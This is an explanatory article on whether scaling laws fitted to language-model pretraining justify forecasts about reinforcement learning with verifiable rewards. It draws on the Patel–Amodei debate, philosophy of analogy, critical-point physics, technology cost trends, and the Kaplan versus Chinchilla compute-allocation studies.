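# When scaling laws for one AI training method can support predictions about another

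## Scaling laws and the stages of language-model training

A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a measure of a model's performance to the computation, model size or data used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe the first stage of training a large language model, in which performance improves with computation so regularly that developers use small training runs to predict the results of large ones. Developers have since devoted a growing share of their computation to a later stage, reinforcement learning, for which far fewer measurements exist. Forecasters often use evidence from the first stage to make predictions about the second. Whether the evidence supports those predictions depends on what each stage does to a model and on what a scaling law means.

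### Pretraining

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over a very large body of text.

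The standard measure of progress is the loss, and lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average over text the model never trained on is the test loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A test loss of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, since e³ is roughly 20.

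Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) restates a common approximation, C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Some researchers instead count GPU-hours, the hours of work by one graphics processor. Better software or a faster chip reduces the GPU-hours but not the FLOP. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that pretraining and reinforcement learning can take different amounts of time for the same FLOP.

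### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

After pretraining, a language model continues documents. Developers usually fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores its attempts get. In an earlier version of this stage, the scores came from a second model trained to imitate human preferences. For mathematics, code and some other subjects, a program can check the outcome instead, and training on these scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the reasoning models of 2024 to 2026.

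In a typical round of RLVR, the model receives a problem with a known answer and writes some reasoning and a final answer. A checker extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. In the usual set-up, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely.

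The model tries each problem several times so that the algorithm can compare the attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems for every update. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong attempts, in proportion to those gaps. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is also why RLVR needs to start from a pretrained model. A network with random weights would almost never produce a right answer, so it would learn nothing from nearly every problem.

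The usual measure of progress here is the pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out problems that the checker accepts. Pretraining loss gives partial credit at every token, whereas the checker passes or fails a whole attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long.

### The power law

In its simplest form the pretraining law reads

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes because ordinary text is partly unpredictable even to an ideal reader. The constant a sets the size of the reducible part, L(C) − E, and depends on the units of C. The exponent b determines how fast the reducible part shrinks as compute grows. The reducible part follows a power law in C, which means that multiplying C by a fixed factor always multiplies L(C) − E by another fixed factor.

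Such laws look like straight lines on charts with logarithmic axes once E is subtracted from the loss, because log(L − E) = log a − b·log C, which is a line with slope −b. Without the subtraction, the line bends. If the loss starts at 4, with E = 2 and b = 0.1, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by about 10%, but the seventh lowers it by only about 4%, even though each increase shrinks the reducible part, L − E, by about a fifth.

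An exponent read off a chart can depend heavily on whether the fit includes the constant term E. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted published losses for six models of different sizes from one family, with and without E, and the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. Subtracting E first doesn't easily solve this, because it requires a very accurate estimate of E, which normally comes from the same fit.

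The law in C also depends on how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, since different splits give different losses. Lu derives the law from a two-part formula, L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β), by assuming the best split at every budget. The compute exponent b is then αβ/(α + β), so if α and β are both 0.3, b is 0.15. Because the curve assumes the best split, a badly balanced run has a higher loss than the curve predicts for the same compute.

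In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With b = 0.05 and E = 0, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out this millionfold increase and explains that it is hard to see on the usual charts, because the horizontal axis covers many powers of ten while the vertical axis covers about half of one. With a realistic E, halving the total loss takes even more compute, and once the loss is below twice E, no amount of compute can halve it.

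Forethought concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and predictability is what forecasters care about. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) likewise attributes the pretraining law's influence less to the size of its exponents than to the many orders of magnitude over which it holds, which let researchers use small models in place of large ones. The regularity is still an observation about fitted curves. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarise what happens without supplying a complete causal mechanism.

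### Curves for scores with a maximum

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and researchers usually describe scores of this kind with one of two other curves.

The log-linear curve adds a fixed number of points to a model's score for every tenfold increase in compute, so it is a straight line when only the compute axis is logarithmic. It can hold only over a limited range, because the score cannot exceed 100%. A model that scores 40% and gains 10 points per tenfold increase would reach that limit after six increases.

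The S-shaped or sigmoid curve has the limit built in. Khatri and colleagues write it as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling, the highest score a recipe can reach with unlimited compute, according to the fitted curve. A recipe consists of all the choices in a training run except its scale, namely the algorithm, data, architecture and settings. C_mid is the compute at which the score has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve climbs.

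The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic compute axis, so the two shapes are easy to confuse. Shen and colleagues use the log-linear form openly as a local approximation to the S-curve, for runs too short to show where the ceiling lies. An invented recipe shows the danger of forgetting that it is local. Let it start at 20%, with a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1:

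| GPU-hours | S-curve | Straight line through the first three points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 72.7% |

Over the first hundredfold increase in compute the two columns agree. The next tenfold increase brings 3 points where the line promised 16.

Khatri and colleagues show that far beyond its midpoint, the S-curve reduces to A minus a constant times C^(−B), so the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power law, just as the distance to E does in pretraining. The two cases differ in the quantity on the vertical axis and in how much of the curve a typical experiment covers. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) describes accuracy on reinforcement learning problems as a far more bounded measure than next-token prediction. It presents the fitted reinforcement learning curves mainly as a tool for choosing between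 training designs, but says the pretraining laws could have looked that way at first too.

### Five kinds of prediction

People say that a scaling law "predicts" in several senses, and the senses need different amounts of evidence. Imagine a laboratory that has pretrained ten models with one recipe, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP, and has fitted a curve to their losses. It could go on to make any of these predictions:

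1. Interpolation: the loss of an eleventh model with the same recipe at 10²⁰ FLOP, inside the range of the data.
2. Extrapolation: the loss with the same recipe at 10²³ FLOP, a hundred times beyond the largest run.
3. Transfer to a new recipe: the loss at 10²¹ FLOP after a change of architecture or of training text.
4. Transfer to a new method: that reinforcement learning will also improve smoothly with compute, because pretraining did.
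5. Transfer to a new measure: how many programming problems the ten models can solve, given their losses.

Extrapolation requires a curve to keep its shape beyond the measured range, whereas interpolation needs little more than a smooth curve. The risk grows with the distance extrapolated. Khatri and colleagues extended one of their fits from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, a factor of two, but forecasts of future systems may extend a fit by a factor of a thousand. Extrapolation has caused problems even in pretraining. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes how small runs produced discrepancies between the major scaling studies, and cites a literature survey that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those based on small models unreliable.

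The three transfers require a reason, beyond the original curve, to think that the new recipe, method or measure behaves like the old one. Sometimes a researcher can avoid the transfer by measuring the new quantity directly. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for the fifth kind by fitting benchmark pass rates directly to pretraining compute, so a prediction for a larger model is again an extrapolation. Real forecasts often combine several kinds. Someone who uses the smoothness of pretraining loss to predict the coding ability of a model with ten times as much reinforcement learning has changed both the method and the measure, and may also be extrapolating.

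### Laws in compute and trends over time

Many of the most quoted charts of AI progress plot it against date rather than compute. For example, the research organisation METR plots models by release date and time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a steady doubling of the time horizon every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

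Such a trend differs from a scaling law, even when it is just as straight. A scaling law in compute relates performance to the amount of training compute, while a trend over time also depends on how fast developers add compute and improve their recipes. In the example with b = 0.05, halving the loss always takes twenty doublings of compute, but the time this takes can vary while the exponent stays the same. Forethought quotes estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Fourfold growth is two doublings a year, so compute growth alone would halve the loss in ten years. If growth slowed to one doubling a year, it would take twenty. If compute grew fourfold and algorithms also improved at the estimated rate, it would take under six.

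Whitfill and colleagues model the time horizon so that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimate that the horizon will reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the current trend continues. This result depends on an assumption many would dispute, that compute rather than the labour of human or AI researchers limits the discovery of better algorithms.

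A change of training method can also change the slope of a trend over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. That fits the view that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but a trend plotted against date cannot show how much compute the acceleration took, or how much more the next improvement would take.

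## The argument from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the comparison with physical laws

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) criticized people for using pretraining's record to justify optimistic projections about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which he called "laundering the prestige" of pretraining. He described pretraining as "almost as predictable as a physical law of the universe", but wrote that for RLVR "we have no well fit publicly known trend". He added that researchers who had pieced together the scarce public data on reinforcement learning had found discouraging results, and cited Toby Ord's estimate that matching the step from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

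Patel published the essay on 2 December 2025. He is not sceptical of AI in general and expects human-like AI within a decade or two. Taken literally, his criticism does not account for the S-curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted in 2025. But each of those curves describes a single training recipe, and the twofold extrapolation is small compared with the many orders of magnitude that pretraining trends cover.

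### Four steps from loss curves to a forecast

Patel does not spell out the reasoning he objects to. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Pretraining loss follows a stable law as compute grows.
2. RLVR resembles pretraining in the respects that make that law hold.
3. So RLVR will also improve predictably with compute.
4. Each increase in compute buys enough improvement to reach the forecast capability with the compute developers will have.

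The argument depends mostly on step 2. Two training methods can share a network, the chips and much of the software without sharing whatever produces a smooth curve. Checking directly whether they share it would require knowing what produces the curve in pretraining. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues wrote in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the OpenAI study that made these laws famous, that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it "difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted".

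"Improve predictably" in step 3 can be a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that more reinforcement learning compute gives higher scores. The strong claim is that a curve fitted to small runs predicts the score of a much larger run, within a stated error. Pretraining's reputation for predictability is based on the strong claim, but much of what is said about reinforcement learning supports only the weak one.

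Step 4 does not follow from any of the other steps. Suppose two recipes start at 40% on a test and improve linearly with the logarithm of compute, one by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and the other by 1 point. To reach 80%, the first needs 10,000 times the compute and the second needs 10⁴⁰ times. Both are equally predictable, but only the first supports a bullish forecast.

There is also a tension in Patel's charge. If there is no well-fitted trend, the public data support neither optimistic nor pessimistic projections, and an estimate assembled from a few charts has the same weakness. The lack of a trend justifies wide error bars, but a pessimistic projection would require separate evidence that each tenfold increase in scale yields little improvement.

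### Amodei's reply

On 13 February 2026, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel repeated to Amodei that reinforcement learning had "no publicly known scaling law" and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and a co-author of the 2020 scaling paper.

Amodei's answer is close to the best case anyone has made for step 2. He said he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In it, he argued that clever techniques matter little and that about seven things matter a lot: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can "scale to the moon", and two conditions that keep the computation numerically stable. Such objectives include predicting the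 next token and pursuing a goal for reward. Amodei cited game-playing systems of the time, such as AlphaGo and OpenAI's Dota player, as cases of reinforcement learning that had already scaled.

If he is right, the pretraining laws were, as he put it, one example of a wider pattern that also includes reinforcement learning, so forecasters are not carrying anything over from pretraining. The hypothesis already covered reinforcement learning in 2017, so its prestige cannot have come from laws published in 2020. It also deserves some credit for predating the evidence.

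Patel had also argued that laboratories would not pay for practice environments in web browsing and Excel if their models could learn on the job. Amodei compared these environments to the early history of pretraining. GPT-1 trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 trained on a broad scrape of the web and started to generalise. He said reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and that the aim is breadth rather than covering every skill.

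The hypothesis lists ingredients but gives no equation, so it doesn't specify an exponent, curve shape or ceiling. A recipe that gained 1 point per tenfold increase would fit it as well as one that gained 10. It therefore lends some support to the weak claim in step 3, very little to the strong one, and none to step 4.

Amodei went further than the hypothesis when he said that reinforcement learning is "actually just the same". He pointed to other companies' reports that scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rise log-linearly with training, and said that Anthropic sees this on "a wide variety of RL tasks". This pattern is only loosely the same as the one in pretraining, because a log-linear rise in scores has to stop by 100%, while a power law in the reducible loss can continue indefinitely.

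Amodei's remarks about money bear on step 4. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he argued against shifting a much larger share of spending into research because returns are logarithmic and diminish beyond, say, $50 billion a year. With logarithmic returns, doubling the budget yields only 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase. Amodei also expects Anthropic's compute to more than triple each year. At exactly threefold growth, a tenfold increase takes about two years, so a forecast that depends on four such increases would take more than eight years to come true, unless recipes improve or reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute. Both may well happen, but the forecast would then depend on them as well as on the curve.

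### Testimony about unpublished runs

Amodei's statement about Anthropic's own training runs is a report about reinforcement learning from someone who has seen the data, not an inference from pretraining. If the report is accurate and specific enough, it is direct evidence for step 3, which then no longer depends on steps 1 and 2. It doesn't contradict Patel, who said only that no trend was publicly known.

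An inference from pretraining to reinforcement learning fails if the two methods differ in a way that affects the curve, so checking it means comparing the methods. Checking an insider's report means questioning the insider, who may be mistaken, selective or vague. People who defend a forecast sometimes start with the pretraining curves and fall back on insiders' reports when someone challenges the resemblance between the methods. The reports are a separate argument, and confidence in the pretraining curves is not a reason for confidence in them.

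Amodei is well placed to know how Anthropic's runs behave. He gains from optimism about scaling because his company raises large sums from investors, but he also has a strong reason to find out how steep the curves are. Fortune (2026) reported from the same interview that he thinks even a slight miscalculation in spending could ruin the company. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's spending does not fully match Amodei's optimism. That caution is poor evidence against the curves, because a company can trust its training results and still doubt how soon customers will pay for them.

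The bigger problem is that Amodei did not say which tasks he meant, how wide a range of compute the lines cover, whether the training recipe stayed fixed along each line, or whether anyone drew a line before the larger runs finished. A trend over one tenfold increase in compute and a trend over five can both be called log-linear, but they are very different findings for a forecaster. Outsiders also cannot tell how many tasks showed no such trend.

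Insiders don't all draw the same lesson, either. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. Sutskever also has a stake, since he runs a rival company that has raised $3 billion. He could accept every curve Amodei has in mind and still think that they lead to the wrong result, so the two men do not strictly contradict each other. But a listener who relies on trust alone has very little basis for choosing between them.

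### What a resemblance can support

Without published data, the case rests on how far reinforcement learning resembles pretraining. The philosopher Mary Hesse worked out a scheme for such comparisons in the 1960s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes along with its critics. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between a familiar case and a new one. The negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the new one, and any prediction by analogy picks out one of these. For the two training methods, a partial list looks like this:

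| Analogy | Pretraining | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Adjusts the weights of a large network in small steps | Does the same |
| Positive | Loss falls with more compute | Pass rates have risen with more compute in published runs |
| Negative | Gets a signal at every token | Gets a pass or fail for a whole attempt |
| Negative | Learns from text that people collected beforehand | Learns from attempts the model itself writes |
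| Neutral | One curve holds over many orders of magnitude | Unknown |
| Neutral | Small runs predict far larger ones | Unknown beyond short extrapolations |

The number of matching rows does not determine how strong the argument is. The encyclopedia gives an example from Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", for swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", for line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines do. Hesse therefore added the condition that, in the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over. Both methods train the same kind of network, which supports the argument strongly if the network is part of the reason why pretraining loss follows a power law, but only weakly if the reason lies in the text.

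Critics find the condition too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he suggested that it would attract lightning too. He had no causal theory connecting the twelve properties with this attraction, but he called for a test ("Let the experiment be made"), and his prediction was right.

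According to the encyclopedia, an analogy can show that an idea is worth testing, or it can give the idea some degree of probability. Franklin's case is an example of the first, weaker kind of support. The resemblance between pretraining and RLVR easily justified spending compute to find out whether reinforcement learning scales, but a dated forecast also needs a probability and a rate of improvement.

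A neutral analogy can also hold in one case and fail in another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen, with its one electron, but failed for atoms with more. Reinforcement learning could likewise, in principle, succeed with mathematics contests and fail with other tasks.

In *A Material Theory of Induction*, John Norton (2003) goes further than Hesse and denies that there is any general rule for separating good inductions from bad ones. He compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. Chemists rely on the first after a few measurements because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have uniform physical properties. The second is worthless because "wax" is a name for many different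 mixtures. Norton sums up his view as "all induction is local". He notes that even the fact about elements has exceptions, since sulfur has several forms with different melting points.

On Norton's account, step 2 depends on whether training methods are in fact uniform in how they scale. RLVR looks more like wax, because the name covers many algorithms, task collections, checkers and starting models, and the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues use has a separate ceiling for each recipe. Pretraining is also a generic name, but Kaplan and colleagues tested for uniformity within it. For example, they varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, and the loss hardly changed. That result supports inferences from one network shape to another within pretraining, but not inferences about RLVR.

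*The Facts of the Matter* (2022) objects that the main disputes about induction depend on people's standards and aims, and that material facts cannot settle them. This is partly true of forecasting. Two people could agree on every published reinforcement learning run and still disagree about whether to act, because one is deciding whether to lend money for a data centre and the other whether to prepare for a dangerous system. The second may reasonably act on a possibility that the first would dismiss, but that doesn't make the scaling curve any better established.

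### What "like a law of physics" adds

Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that their equations might be analogues of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with the same constant R for every gas. The law leaves out almost everything about the molecules, much as the loss seemed not to depend on most details of a network's design. They noted that the scaling laws lacked an underlying theory like statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of gases from the motion of molecules, and they could not tell which of their results were universal and which depended on the structure of natural language.

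The ideal gas law is an instructive example because it fails for dense gases. It treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, which works when they are far apart. Johannes van der Waals's corrected equation allows for their size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide (44 grams) at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations agree to within half a percent. If the gas is compressed to a quarter of a litre, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 100 bar, while the corrected equation gives about 62. Someone who had measured only the thin gas would have had excellent data and a simple equation, but almost no sign of the error at higher density. Physicists know where the law stops working because they have measured dense gases and have a theory of molecules that explains the failure.

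The pretraining study gave a different warning, that its own equations contradicted each other at large scale. According to its fits, the best use of more compute was to increase the data only slowly, so the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss that another equation allowed for that much data. The two predictions crossed at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point. They expected the relations to apply first to other models that learn to assign high probability to observed data, such as images or video, "and perhaps in other settings as well". RLVR, which rewards correct answers, would be one of those other settings.

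Physics has cases in which one regularity covers very different systems, and they are the best model for what step 2 requires. Robert Batterman's *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017) describes the standard example. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks as a power of the distance to that temperature. The exponent is about 0.35 for both carbon dioxide and xenon. Magnetisation similarly shrinks as a magnet approaches its own critical temperature, with an exponent of 0.315 in a standard model of a three-dimensional magnet. Batterman counts this as the same exponent within experimental error. In two dimensions, as in a thin magnetic film, the exponent is 1/8.

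A fluid and a block of magnetic metal share an exponent, while a block and a thin film of the same metal do not. Physicists group these systems by their dimension and by the symmetry that changes at the critical point, not by their chemical make-up. Renormalization group theory explains why. Near the critical point, fluctuations occur at every scale from the molecular to the visible, and the details of the forces between molecules stop affecting the exponent. Pretraining and RLVR train the same model, much as the block and the film are made of the same metal, but the physical examples show that a shared material is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared exponent. Physicists needed a theory to identify which similarities mattered.

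The history also shows that a correct analogy can carry over a wrong number. Pierre Curie noticed in 1895 that the curves for magnetised nickel looked like those for carbon dioxide, as *Critical-point universality and fluids* (Levelt Sengers, Hocken and Sengers, 1977) recounts. In 1907 Pierre Weiss modelled a theory of nickel on van der Waals's equation for fluids. The resemblance Curie saw was real, but theories of Weiss's type give an exponent of 1/2, which is wrong for both three-dimensional magnets and fluids. The error matters over a wide range. Coming 100 times closer to the critical temperature shrinks the density difference tenfold if the exponent is 1/2, but only fivefold if it is 0.35. Even after theorists had a better account, fluids were hard to fit to the pattern for years.

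Theory of this kind is only beginning to appear for scaling laws. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the scaling exponents of any modern language model. Their own theory derives the exponents from statistical properties of text, but it covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance.

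### Trends that predict without being laws

A forecaster can reply that none of this matters much, because people make good predictions from regularities that nobody would call laws of nature, without knowing why they hold. Pretraining curves are useful because they have predicted well, and reinforcement learning curves could be useful in the same way.

The reply is right, and studies of technology prices support it. The best-known trend of this type is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a generalised version, in which the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year, on 53 technologies from transistors to beer. For each test, they chose a year in the past, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes before it, and compared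 the resulting forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and found that long-term trends are consistent enough to be useful, even without information about why a particular cost rose or fell. The trends sometimes broke, but not sharply or often enough to make forecasting pointless.

The value of the study lies in how it treats error. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is

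K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a technology's yearly fluctuations, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from random shocks that accumulate over time. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, and it is the larger term in long-range forecasts. For a technology that fluctuates as much as solar panels, with K around 0.15, a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes has a typical error of a factor of 4.5 in either direction. With 16 yearly changes, the factor is 2.7. The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, and Farmer and Lafond had to allow for shocks that persist from one year to the next. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

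These results probably make trend forecasting look slightly more accurate than it is, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. They judged improvement on the full record, including years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. Technologies that improved faster also did so more erratically, which is relevant to RLVR because it is improving so fast. They also suggest that Moore's law may be only an approximation that holds for 50 years or less.

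Experience curves resemble scaling laws even more closely. In 1936 Theodore Wright, studying aeroplanes, found that unit cost fell by a constant factor with every doubling of cumulative production, which is a power law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested this on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) and found that it forecast about as well as a simple trend over time. The two methods perform alike because production usually grows at a steady percentage, which makes their equations equivalent. The paper takes no position on what causes the relation between cost and production.

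The trend over time and the experience curve give different predictions when the rate of production changes. Suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of production, and production has doubled every two years. If production now doubles only every four years, the trend over time still predicts a 20% fall every two years, while the experience curve predicts one every four. The right choice depends on whether production caused the fall in cost, which the old data cannot show. Lafond and colleagues therefore say that using experience curves for policy requires a causal link. The same condition applies to predicting what a laboratory would gain by spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning. A chart that follows one recipe as training continues can help with that prediction, but a chart of successive released models also includes the effects of improved recipes.

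The technology studies therefore support forecasting without a theory, but they test only whether each technology can be extrapolated from its own past. Farmer and Lafond compare nuclear and solar power, which both appeared in the 1950s as new ways to make electricity. By 2013 the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. Someone who projected the cost of one from the trend in the other would have been wrong by a factor of thousands. When Farmer and Lafond forecast solar prices, they took the slope from solar data alone. They used the other technologies only to set one parameter, for how long shocks persist, and to judge how large the errors were likely to be. Pretraining can similarly provide methods for fitting curves and experience of how far extrapolations tend to miss, but the slope for reinforcement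 learning has to come from reinforcement learning runs.

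## What has been measured for pretraining

The evidence that pretraining loss follows a stable law as compute grows comes mainly from two large studies, from 2020 and 2022. Both found power laws, but their recommendations for how to spend compute conflicted, and later researchers found mistakes in each. The corrections changed the numbers in the law much more than its general shape.

### Two studies with different advice

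Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embeddings, the weights that represent the vocabulary and token positions. The training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. To measure the effect of model size, they trained models of different sizes on all the data until further training hardly helped. To measure the effect of data, they trained one architecture on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the model with the lowest loss for each amount of compute.

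The loss fell as a power law in parameters (exponent 0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050). Doubling the number of parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. The trends covered six orders of magnitude in parameters, eight in compute and a little over two in data.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" used the same runs to estimate how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27. The paper said that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers acted accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

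Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the exponent for the best model size in three ways:

- Training curves: they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.50.
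- Fixed budgets: they chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each, and located the best size with a parabola. The exponent was 0.49.
- Formula: they fitted L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) to the final losses of all the runs. The exponent was 0.46.

All three imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. With a thousand times more compute, the model should be 155 times larger and the data 6.5 times larger under the earlier 2020 rule, whereas both should be 32 times larger with an exponent of 0.50.

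Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 190 times their largest fixed budget. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss was lower than Gopher's on every part of a large collection of test texts. Other differences may have contributed to this result, because Chinchilla also used a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), and its larger training set may have included more of the test material. The comparison also tested a prediction of which model would be better, which is easier than predicting the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

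### Tracing the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which is called decay. Kaplan and colleagues planned the decay for about 130 billion tokens in every run, then used losses from much earlier in training as the results for shorter runs. A run planned to stop at that earlier point would have had a lower loss. In this account, Kaplan and colleagues overstated the loss of short runs in their 2020 study and so underestimated what a model could learn from less data.

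The explanation was plausible but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 result on two datasets with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They then corrected one suspected problem at a time and refitted the exponent for the best model size. They started from 0.88, the raw exponent that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting it to 0.73 to account for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes per update.

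| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decay matched to the length of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned to model size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run barely changed the exponent, and the final set-up reached about 0.5 with no decay. The other three corrections accounted for nearly all of the change. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the compute of the network's last layer, an omission of roughly 10% for their larger models but 90% for the smallest. Their warmup of 1.6 billion tokens was so long that small models needed extra data to get through it. They also used batches of about half a million tokens, so the small models received only a few hundred updates.

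These three mistakes changed the exponent because they were all worst for small models. A mistake that raises the loss by a similar amount at every scale mostly shifts the curve up, while one that fades as models grow changes its slope. Leaving out learning-rate decay is a mistake of the first kind. Porian and colleagues found that adding decay lowered the loss substantially at both small and large scales but hardly affected the best way to divide compute.

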